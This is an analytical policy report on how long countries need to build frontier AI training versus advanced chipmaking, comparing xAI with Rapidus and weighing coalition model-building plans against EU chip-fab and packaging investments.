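# How long countries need to build frontier AI training and advanced chipmaking, and where they should invest

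## What a country needs to train frontier models and to make AI chips

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best at the time. Developers train and run such models on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs that carry out the enormous number of calculations required. A country that wants advanced AI of its own can try to train frontier models, make AI chips, or do both. Newcomers have so far progressed much faster at training models than at making chips.

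Elon Musk founded the American developer xAI on 9 March 2023, according to Quartz. The company released Grok 3 in February 2025, about 23 months after its founding and 19 months after Musk announced it publicly on 12 July 2023. An early version of Grok 3 had topped Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose between answers from unnamed models, according to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up the chipmaker Rapidus in 2022. It has received $15 billion from the Japanese government but had still not begun commercial production in December 2026, according to Reuters reporting in 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026).

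The lead time of a capability is the time from the decision to fund it to a stated result. Comparisons between training and chipmaking are often misleading because they use an early result for models and a late one for chips. Choosing comparable results requires understanding what each kind of work involves.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100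 independent experts.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of particular tasks, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. The experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also found that during 2025 more of the improvement came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. A developer therefore needs chips to serve its users as well as to train.

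National projects often work on a far smaller scale. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model its developers call sovereign, reports a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) at a cost of some €500,000. Pre-training took about 235,000 of those GPU-hours. In early 2025, xAI had a cluster of 200,000 newer GPUs, which could supply 250,000 GPU-hours in an hour and a quarter.

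Published totals also leave out much of the computing a project uses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, lists GPU-hours that add up to about 53,000, but only for the steps that led to the released model. The list excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. These omissions matter to a government because a team learns much of what works from failed runs. A frontier training capability means the people, methods, data and computing power needed to train a frontier model *and its successors*, so one successful run does not establish it.

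A developer can get a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

People are the easiest input to underrate. Musk started xAI with 11 researchers, several of them from Google DeepMind, so the company began with experience that other firms had paid for. Researchers' mobility can also hurt a country. Britain's universities helped to produce DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the sale to show how hard it is to keep talent.

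The remaining inputs are the AI chips a developer can use and the data centres and electricity to run them, which together make up computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in April 2025 the United States held about 75% of the world's computing power, China 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%.

Electricity could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030, according to Chatham House, which reports that the power required to train frontier models has been doubling every year. More efficient chips ease the problem. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough spare electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the projected American figure. But Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Huawei's chips,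 that electricity would provide only as much computing power as roughly 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment.

### How firms make an AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia design chips with specialised software, and only firms in the United States and allied countries supply the advanced versions. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture, while Huawei relies on China's SMIC (Dale, 2025, *Sovereign AI in 2025*). Design still depends on the manufacturer, which has to give each customer a process design kit, a package of data on what its factory can make. The customer cannot finish its design without a finished kit.

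The factory, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers. It lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeats the cycle many times until layers of circuitry cover the wafer. The printing step, called lithography, uses light and largely determines how small the circuits can be. The industry labels each generation of chipmaking technology, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC now makes 2nm chips in volume, while SMIC's advanced capacity is at 7nm.

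Immersion DUV lithography sends deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. It is the most advanced kind of lithography that China may import, though it may not import every model. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light and prints finer patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines commercially. SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV, so Dale's claim that chips at 7nm and below require it is slightly too strict. Rhodium Group writes, more precisely, that SMIC can go below 7nm only with a significant loss of yield, which is the share of chips from a wafer that work. A factory that can make working chips can still be commercially useless if most of the chips on each wafer fail.

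The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside it. Without this memory, an AI chip cannot get data fast enough to run at full speed. In the last stage, packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and its memory into one unit and tests it. Packaging requires its own facilities. Rapidus, for example, is adding packaging and chip analysis alongside its wafer line in Hokkaido (Wang, 2026, *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis*).

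| Stage | Leading firms | Main Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of EUV | SMEE |
| Other fab equipment | American and Japanese firms, including KLA and Tokyo Electron | Naura |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 85% together; Micron (United States), 15% | CXMT |
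| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC | JCET |

The firms in the middle column are far ahead in volume as well as in technology. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity below 7nm alone is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7nm. Strength at one stage of production also does not make up for weakness at another. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) for 1.2 million of Huawei's AI chips on pessimistic assumptions and for more than 6 million on generous ones. How many become finished chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The United States bans sales of this memory to China, and CXMT has yet to prove that it can make it in quantity.

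### Why a state can choose one without the other

A country can train AI models on chips it buys, without making any, as the United Arab Emirates has done. In mid-2023 a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, which topped a leaderboard of open models, and the country later reached a preliminary agreement with Nvidia for 500,000 advanced chips a year. The developers of the Indian-language model trained it on Nvidia's H200 chips. xAI also reached the frontier with GPUs it bought.

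A country can also be strong in chipmaking without training frontier models. Taiwan has the leading fabs and the Netherlands has ASML, but neither country has produced a frontier model. A finance ministry can therefore treat training and chipmaking as separate investments and ask how much each would return, and how soon.

A country can build frontier AI training and chipmaking separately, but the two are less separate when it comes to keeping them. A country that trains on imported chips needs a foreign company to keep selling them and a foreign government to keep allowing the sales. Putting the data centre on home soil does not remove this dependence. Chatham House's researchers note that the UAE's giant Stargate project relies on Nvidia and OpenAI. A country with its own fab also remains dependent on foreign suppliers if the fab's machines come from abroad.

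### Three end points

A country can buy either capability without the other, so a fair comparison must use the same definition of "finished" for both. Three definitions are reasonable.

1. **A first working result.** In training, this is a model of the developer's own that performs useful tasks. In chipmaking, it is a working circuit from a pilot line, the small production line on which a manufacturer develops its process.
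2. **Competitive output in volume.** A developer gets here when it offers large numbers of users a model about as good as the best. A chipmaker gets here when customers would choose its chips over an established supplier's and its yield is high enough to sustain the business.
3. **Independence from foreign suppliers.** The country could go on training new models, or go on making competitive chips, if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it.

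The distance between the first and second points is especially long in chipmaking. Rapidus has shown working transistors at 2nm, but in November 2026 it was reportedly still struggling to combine them into working memory cells, which every processor contains (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It also needs buyers, and in July no customer had committed to a volume order (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*).

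Comparing mismatched milestones at the same two companies can give a very distorted result. xAI launched its first model, Grok 1, in November 2023, eight months after its founding. Rapidus now expects to mass-produce high-performance AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). That fiscal year begins in April 2028, more than five years after Rapidus was founded. Comparing xAI's first model with Rapidus's full factory makes chipmaking seem to take about eight times as long.

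Chipmaking is still much slower, but most of the eightfold gap came from comparing xAI's first working result with Rapidus's competitive output. From founding to competitive output, xAI took 23 months and Rapidus will take at least 63, nearly three times as long. xAI had its first working result, Grok 1, after eight months. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reports that Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, so its first transistors came at least 27 months after its founding, more than three times as long. Both ratios are minimums, and the second understates the gap because people could use Grok 1, while nobody can use a test transistor.

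Neither company is anywhere near the third end point, and it is disputed whether any country is. Dale calls China arguably the only truly sovereign nation in AI, since it has firms at every layer, whereas the United States has no maker of complete lithography machines. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for those two countries. Having a domestic firm at each stage should not be enough to qualify, because a fab that loses its suppliers needs replacements that work as well. China falls short of that standard too, since foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold there, by Rhodium Group's figures. Rhodium Group nevertheless considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency on its own.

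### Three views on where to invest

The choice is hardest for middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with significant economic or technical strength. They cannot afford everything, and their advisers fall roughly into three camps.

Some people would fund a frontier AI developer first. They argue that a good team can get results within a few years using chips it buys, even if it ends up as a fast follower, meaning it stays a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier.

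Another would put chips and chipmaking equipment first, because these take the longest to build and contain the chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off from it.

The third would do neither on a large scale. It would instead spend on secure access to computing power and on wide use of AI, relying where possible on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

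## The case for funding a frontier AI developer first

People who would fund a developer first expect frontier models to determine which economies grow and which armies win. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country without such a model must choose between dependency and weakness. It can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may restrict the service, copy sensitive data or demand worse terms. Or it can use foreign AI sparingly and fall behind the countries that use it freely.

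The risk of losing access became concrete in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. Within days, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded with *The Moonshot* (2026), a costed plan for a frontier developer outside the United States and China. He wrote that the US government had acted over domestic cybersecurity concerns and that its allies lost the model as a side effect.

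The argument also depends on a newcomer being able to train a frontier model. Its supporters say this is achievable because a newcomer has to build little from scratch. A coalition can buy chips and hire people who have already trained frontier models, much as xAI did. Training is also unusually easy to fund jointly, because it costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of running the model rises with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Several countries can pay for the writing together, and each can then print as many copies as it needs.

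### Leicht's plan

Leicht thinks no single government could afford the project or withstand American pressure to abandon it. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. He would also include Taiwan but thinks it unlikely to join. He doubts that Britain, South Korea or Japan would join at first, because each still hopes to do better by negotiating with Washington on its own. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Each would make a non-refundable payment at the start, because the United States would try to buy members off one at a time.

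The coalition would own a company organised like an existing frontier lab. About seven founders with strong research records would run it from several cities. It would absorb teams from firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere but drop their management structures, because top researchers, Leicht believes, have lost faith in those companies. Governments would deal with the company only through "project czars", officials of ministerial rank with expert staff, who would keep ordinary bureaucracy away from the research. In return for carrying the early risk, the member states would own the shares and could later sell some of them, as with Airbus.

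The company would need about 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, and data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Leicht based this estimate on what one major American lab already plans to build. His project would serve fewer customers than such a lab but might do more research. He rejects the idea that a few million dollars would be enough, which is the reported cost of the final training run for some Chinese models. As with the Indian-language model, that figure excludes the experiments. It also excludes the AI agents that now write much of a lab's code. Leicht says that he is no expert on data centres and that his numbers could be far off, though he trusts the order of magnitude.

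| Item | Estimate over four years, $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and government-owned computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Grid improvements and power stations | 10 |
| Electricity | 3 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

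Leicht's items add up to about $500 billion, the round figure he gives, but some are questionable. He allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, who would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion electricity budget looks too small. Data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts around the clock use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, so the budget would cover a single year at roughly $62 per megawatt-hour. These errors amount to a few billion dollars in each direction. The estimate for chips and data centres matters far more because it makes up nearly three fifths of the total.

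Leicht's figure is also far above those in the blueprint. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion, less than a tenth of what Leicht would spend on hardware. Part of the gap arises because the blueprint prices only one run and one cluster, though it notes that a leading lab may undertake several such projects a year. Its projections also extend past growth rates, and it acknowledges much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion per run by 2026, when its own figure is $1.1 billion. A treasury that wants a lasting capability should plan for a figure closer to Leicht's.

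The $80 billion to reduce political opposition would hold down household energy bills, subsidise electricity for industry, and compensate workers and regions that the project harms. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", but points out that governments spent hundreds of billions shielding their economies from Covid and the energy crisis.

### How soon, and how likely

Researchers would start on the first day with rented machines and repurposed government supercomputers. Leicht expects the project to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters coming online. If things go well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting.

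That schedule is tight. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, which leaves six months at most to train a frontier model on the project's own hardware. Most of the early work would therefore have to run on rented chips. The budget for this is substantial, since $25 billion would cover 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. But the project would have to find an owner with a cluster of that size available who is willing to rent it to a new competitor.

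The two years would begin only after negotiations. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that taking six months to authorise the money would add at least $100 billion to the price. By then, chips would be scarcer, the leading labs would be further ahead and Washington would be more alert to the threat. The project would still depend on American chips after its launch, and Leicht proposes protecting those purchases by threatening to withhold chipmaking supplies that the United States needs.

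The $500 billion would get a coalition to the frontier, but staying there would take more spending, because a frontier model "helps for about three months", as Leicht puts it, before others overtake it. American labs pay for the next model out of sales to a huge market. A European developer would at first depend on government contracts, subsidies and perhaps rules that pushed local firms to buy from it. Unless it built a successful business, it would need further public money to stay at the frontier.

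Leicht, who wrote the most detailed plan for a frontier developer, does not expect any of this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, and that political awareness lags too far behind what the project would need. He still prefers deals in which middle powers host data centres for American labs and get guaranteed access to their models in return. He would recommend funding a frontier developer only if Washington blocked such deals and governments found the will to pay. By October he was arguing for tying European industry to American frontier labs. Caffarra (2026) attacks that position in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* as a recipe for deeper capture.

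His doubts are mostly about politics. A reply by the blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, builds on them by suggesting that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain for access, and turn it into Leicht's project only if bargaining fails. The United States could break up either coalition by getting members to leave one at a time, but the bargaining coalition would cost far less to try.

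### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht argues that a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, fails exactly when a country needs it. Many governments would rather fund one than face a bill of $500 billion. But if the United States withholds its best models, and those models are as decisive as people fear, a country whose own model is months behind is still at the mercy of those with better ones. If the United States keeps selling, the country can import the better models and spend its money on using them well.

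A lockdown would also make following harder. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that people use "follower" for two different kinds of developer. Some would do all their own research but be four months slower. They would spend almost as much as a frontier lab and never have the best model to sell. Others would watch the leaders and copy them, partly through distillation. If the labs kept their best models to themselves, copiers could not distil them or see what to aim for, while the labs would be using those models to speed up their own research.

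Garicano and Saa-Requejo make the best case for a follower in *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay. They want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". They argue that a somewhat better model adds little to most work because other things hold organisations back. A tax authority, for example, can use existing models to flag suspicious returns. It is slow because it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a frontier model will not remove those requirements.

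If they are right, both halves of Leicht's argument weaken. After a cut-off, a country with a year-old model is worse off than the United States, but much better off than a country with no model it can rely on. A government also has to choose before it knows whether access will last. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore treat the shared model as an option that becomes valuable if a foreign state rations access or one supplier tries to lock in its customers.

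They also expect open-weight models to hold prices down. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Chinese developers already provide this low-priced competition, so a model from the middle powers would add much to it only if the Chinese models disappeared, fell too far behind or became politically unacceptable.

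The disagreement depends largely on what a country wants the model for. In cyber defence, a lag of a few months could be disastrous, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's older model misses. The same lag hardly matters in tax administration, and industrial research lies somewhere between. Leicht conceded to 80,000 Hours that a few months' lead on a new material may matter little while factories take two years to turn it into a product, though he expects leads to compound as production speeds up. He would also welcome followers that governments could encourage cheaply, since they offer secure models for undemanding uses and can learn from confidential data. A follower is therefore reasonable insurance for ordinary economic activity but poor insurance for national security, Leicht's main concern.

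The case for a follower is weakest on cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call their model "probably affordable" but give no budget. A finished model keeps working after a cut-off, but its developers can then improve it only through their own research. The better prepared they are to do that research, the closer their costs come to those of a frontier lab. A cheap follower that relies on copying would help a country for a while after a cut-off, but would then fall further behind the frontier.

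Abecassis and colleagues raise four more objections. They warn that the licences of open-weight models can forbid military use, and that governments may stop developers from releasing the most capable ones. A coalition that trained its own models would avoid both problems. The other two objections are economic and harder to answer. High fixed costs favour whichever developer sells the most, and leaders can put their profits into the next model while a follower needs subsidies year after year.

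### Pooled development and the "CERN for AI"

Most proposals for public development are far smaller than Leicht's, but they share his belief that countries must act together. Europe already has 35 national language models, and none is competitive (Kostanic, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion each are unlikely to change much when American private investment in AI came to nearly $286 billion in 2025.

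Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies contribute money, computing power, data and staff to a partnership with a few core sites, and receive rights to its models in return. They count on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and on existing machines such as Germany's 24,000-GPU Jupiter. Together these would have a little over 500,000 chips, about a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. Researchers and companies will also want to use them for other work. The partnership would try to make up for the shortage with better methods and a focus on reliability.

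Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes researchers born elsewhere who now work in California. It is the number of people a partnership might attract home if it paid salaries that compete with those of American labs.

Unlike Leicht, Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that missed the frontier would still have attracted researchers, collected data and built infrastructure. But they concede that only a model competitive with the frontier would free the partnership's members from the choice between dependency and weakness. So they agree with Leicht that falling short would be a failure, at least for the purpose that matters most to them.

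Countries already pool resources to run a model. Supercomputing centres and cloud companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia jointly serve Apertus, an open Swiss model (Taylor and Tan, 2025). This shares the cost of running the model, which the blueprint compares to printing copies of a book, but the more expensive work of training it, which is like writing the book, still needs funding.

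Many of these proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the name, for purposes as different as testing models for safety and building frontier ones. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, is one of the most detailed proposals. It called for €30–35 billion over three years to give a new institution competitive computing power, with several lines of research into trustworthy AI.

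At least one of its co-authors has since "definitely moved away from" a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading labs, according to a comment that person left under the essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo. The co-author also expressed doubt about strategies that rely on open models, because a US government evaluation had found Chinese ones falling further behind.

Daan Juijn was the corresponding author of the think tank's 2025 blueprint for the institution. He now argues, in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), that Europe is so far behind that it should assume it has lost the race to build large language models. The European Commission wants €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors, and he says the big American cloud companies spend that much in one quarter of 2026. He would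 still back some long shots, such as "world models" that learn how the physical environment behaves, but he thinks most of the money should go to energy, semiconductors, data centres and robotics.

He had also seen a smaller attempt falter. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit research organisation that was to exist by the end of March 2026 but missed that date. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, describes the initiative as unable to hire leading researchers without money or raise money without leading researchers, while its advisers disagreed about what it should build. The account mixes real events with fictional characters. Its writers acknowledge on the scenario's website, Europe 2031 (2026), that Leicht's advice heavily shaped the story, so his pessimism and theirs are not independent judgements.

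European governments have since gone ahead on a small scale. In December 2026 they agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, which has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). An AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), puts the lab's computing power at 100 million GPU-hours a year. xAI's cluster of early 2025 could have supplied that many GPU-hours in three weeks.

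## The case for investing in chips and chipmaking equipment first

The European Commission hopes to raise around €30 billion from governments and investors for a single advanced chip fab, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. That is many times the European Future AI Lab's starting budget.

People who would invest in chips and chipmaking equipment first argue that the speed that makes frontier training attractive also makes a lead in it hard to keep. If one newcomer can reach the frontier in two years, others can too, and by Leicht's own estimate a new model helps for only about three months. Chip factories and lithography machines take far longer to develop, but rivals have to put in those years too. A country that has mastered either technology can therefore expect to keep its lead, earn money from it and use it in negotiations.

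The difficulty of making advanced chips and chipmaking equipment protects established producers from new competitors, so the argument is much stronger for the Netherlands, which already has ASML, than for a country that would start from nothing. Supporters of the argument disagree about what Europe should do. Some want it to build an advanced fab despite the difficulty, because they think it cannot safely depend on factories in Asia and the United States. Others would strengthen a few stages of production in which European firms already lead, and use that lead as leverage to get everything else.

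### The plan for a European fab

During the Covid pandemic, European carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. When sales recovered, Asian chipmakers had already sold the capacity to customers who paid more. *The Fab is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper by Mike Miller for the think tank GLOBSEC, cites a senior German official who put Germany's loss in 2021 at about €40 billion. The EU responded with the Chips Act of 2023, hoping to double its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030.

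The EU's share is still about 10%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) credits the Act with five pilot lines and over €52 billion of committed investment, but says that Europe's sovereignty "has not yet materially improved". By then, Intel had scrapped plans for two large fabs in Germany. According to a footnote, the 10% covers only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, from chip designers to equipment makers, so the fab that TSMC is building in Dresden will do more for European production than for the official share.

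Miller reports that the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, concluded in 2025 that the target was "deeply disconnected from reality" and would require Europe to quadruple production. Market growth has since made the target harder to reach. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) gives world chip sales of $796 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $1.91 trillion for 2027. To double its share of a market that grows 2.4 times, Europe would have to sell nearly five times as much.

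Most of that growth comes from AI, and AI-related components should make up over 70% of the market by 2030. If European firms sold none of these components, they would need more than two thirds of the rest of the market to reach 20% of the total. So Europe can hardly meet its target without making AI chips, and it depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5nm.

The Commission proposed a replacement law, the Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It gives "the highest priority" to a fab for AI chips and other semiconductors. The fab would be the first in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, including chiplets (small dies joined into one larger processor). An earlier draft specified chips of 3nm and below, according to Agence Europe's *EUR320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy*, while *EU doesn’t give up on leading-edge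 manufacturing ambitions* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a fab for chips below 2nm.

The Commission envisages pilot production between 2030 and 2033. That would be only a first working result, and Rapidus's experience suggests that competitive output in volume could take years more. The fab therefore cannot contribute much to a 2030 target. The funding may also run past 2030. The National's *Making our own choices EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026) estimates the cost of reaching 20% by 2030 at €120 billion, but Agence Europe says the Commission hopes to mobilise that sum for the whole sector by 2035.

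In early December 2026 the fab was still only a proposal in a draft law. Ministers had debated the draft on 24 September (Council of the European Union, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026), and the European Parliament had sent it to its industry committee (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026). On 2 December the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians, adopted an opinion calling for faster procedures (*Chips Act 2.0*).

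The funding is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Advanced chips* puts the cost at €20–40 billion in public and private money, depending on the design, and describes the first step as an informal call for expressions of interest that "may be launched". The EU's contribution also depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. In its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the industry association ESIA was still asking in November for a protected share of the budget for semiconductors.

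### Know-how and customers

Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor expert at the OECD, doubts that money can buy entry to leading-edge manufacturing. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, he describes the business as an oligopoly defined by scale, experience and knowledge of the process. These advantages reinforce one another. A manufacturer improves its yield by running large numbers of wafers, finding out why chips fail and adjusting the process. The firm with the most customers gains the most experience, which makes its chips cheaper and attracts more customers. A new €30 billion fab can have the same machines, but it starts without that experience.

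Europe could meet Kleinhans's objection by inviting a company that already has the process knowledge. In his CEPA article, Christopher Cytera proposes using public money to make building in Europe as cheap as building in Asia, and leaving TSMC and Samsung to run the fabs. But this would give supporters of a European fab only part of what they want, because the foreign company would keep the process knowledge and could change its mind, as Intel did.

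Even a working fab would need customers. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, predicts that it would export all its wafers to the United States, so Europe would be subsidising production for others. His scepticism is more credible because ASML would presumably sell machines to the fab, though he also uses it to argue for weakening the EU's AI Act. European demand comes mainly from carmakers and industrial firms, which rely on 28nm and 22nm chips. Miller estimates in *The Next Silicon Decade* that chips below 7nm account for less than 5% of European demand for wafers.

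Fabs sell mostly to chip designers, and Europe also has few of those. European design companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip-design revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €525m plan to tackle Europe's chip design crisis* (2026). In November, the EU launched a platform to help them, which offers grants of up to €16 million. Nvidia and AMD dominate AI chip design, so to make AI chips, a European fab would need them to choose an untested manufacturer over TSMC.

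The Commission accepts much of this. Its draft concluded from the first Act that investment in supply is not enough without stronger demand (Euronews, 2026), and its final proposal warns that new capacity may otherwise stand partly idle. It hopes to create that demand itself. A companion law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would encourage new data centres across the EU, and public buyers could favour secure suppliers when they purchase equipment for essential services. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association, treats the two laws as a pair, with one building capacity and the other providing buyers for it. Finland's technology industry federation thinks the framework is right but that its success depends on who decides where the money goes (Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026)).

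But public data centres would not need enough chips to keep a large fab busy. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of the largest size, and each Nvidia Blackwell chip uses two. If half the processors worked, one wafer would supply 15 chips. The five planned European gigafactories, which would have about 500,000 AI chips in total, would then need about 33,000 wafers. A fab like the one in Dresden, which will be able to process 40,000 wafers a month, could make these in less than a month. Even the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan would take it only five months.

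Data centres also need other advanced chips, and they replace their hardware every few years, so the real demand would be somewhat higher. A leading-edge fab might also be smaller than the Dresden fab. But it would have to win commercial customers year after year, and the gigafactories should open years before the fab could supply them.

Supporters' better reply is that the fab need not sell to Europeans. World demand for AI chips is growing very fast, and TSMC also makes its most advanced chips largely for American companies. Taiwan gains influence from this because those companies have no other supplier. A European newcomer's customers could return to TSMC or Samsung, so the fab would give Europe little influence in normal times. It would be more useful in an emergency if its contracts gave European buyers priority. Miller wants every large subsidy to carry that condition.

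Europe's low demand for advanced chips is also a weaker guide to its exposure than Miller suggests. He calculates that losing chips below 2nm would affect less than 1% of direct domestic production, whereas losing older ones would paralyse industries that produce more than a fifth of GDP. The first figure covers AI hardware made in Europe, of which there is hardly any, but not the banks, factories and hospitals that use AI running on imported chips. Their losses could be large and would grow as they came to rely on AI.

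The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first assessment of the Chips Act 2.0 in January and passed a revised version with reservations in March. It still wanted a better analysis of Europe's higher production costs, the risk of using capital poorly, and what would happen if the expected demand failed to appear. In its first opinion, the board had also pointed to strong demand for chips in Europe and elsewhere, and told the Commission to justify its measures for stimulating demand or drop them. Strong demand suggests that buyers exist, but it doesn't show that they would choose this fab.

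### Specialising in a few indispensable stages

Miller would abandon the 20% target. He thinks Europe should aim to control a few stages that other countries cannot do without, and use that control to secure access to the rest. He calls this "deterrence by interdependence". Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient. If every country has to depend on others, a middle power may get more security from being hard to replace at one stage than from being mediocre at all of them. Some of this thinking appears in the Chips Act 2.0, whose strategic projects are supposed to promote the European industry's "indispensability", according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

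The dispute over Nexperia shows how even a modest stage of chipmaking, such as packaging, can become a chokepoint. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple, cheap chips for cars. In September 2025 the Dutch government seized control of the company to stop the transfer of technology and production. China responded in October by banning exports from Nexperia's packaging plants in China, which handled around 70% of the wafers the company made in Europe. Volkswagen and Stellantis warned that they might soon have to stop production. Exports resumed only after a trade deal between the United States and China in November.

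The Commission cites the Nexperia case to justify its new law, but an advanced fab would not have helped. Nexperia already had a fab in Europe but no packaging. Miller therefore proposes a network of packaging and testing plants across several countries, and compares three of these plants with one advanced fab.

| | One advanced fab | Three packaging and testing plants |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €30 billion | €13.8 billion |
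| Public subsidy | €10 billion | €4 billion |
| Direct jobs | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| Time to first output | 48–60 months | 18–24 months |

Miller based the first column on Intel's plan for Magdeburg in Germany and the second largely on its plan for a packaging plant in Poland. Intel cancelled both, so packaging plants are no safer from a foreign company cancelling its plans. He also claims that €6–7 billion of the fab's subsidy would leave Europe, because equipment makes up 60–70% of the cost. But some of that equipment would come from ASML, which is Dutch, so the loss would be smaller.

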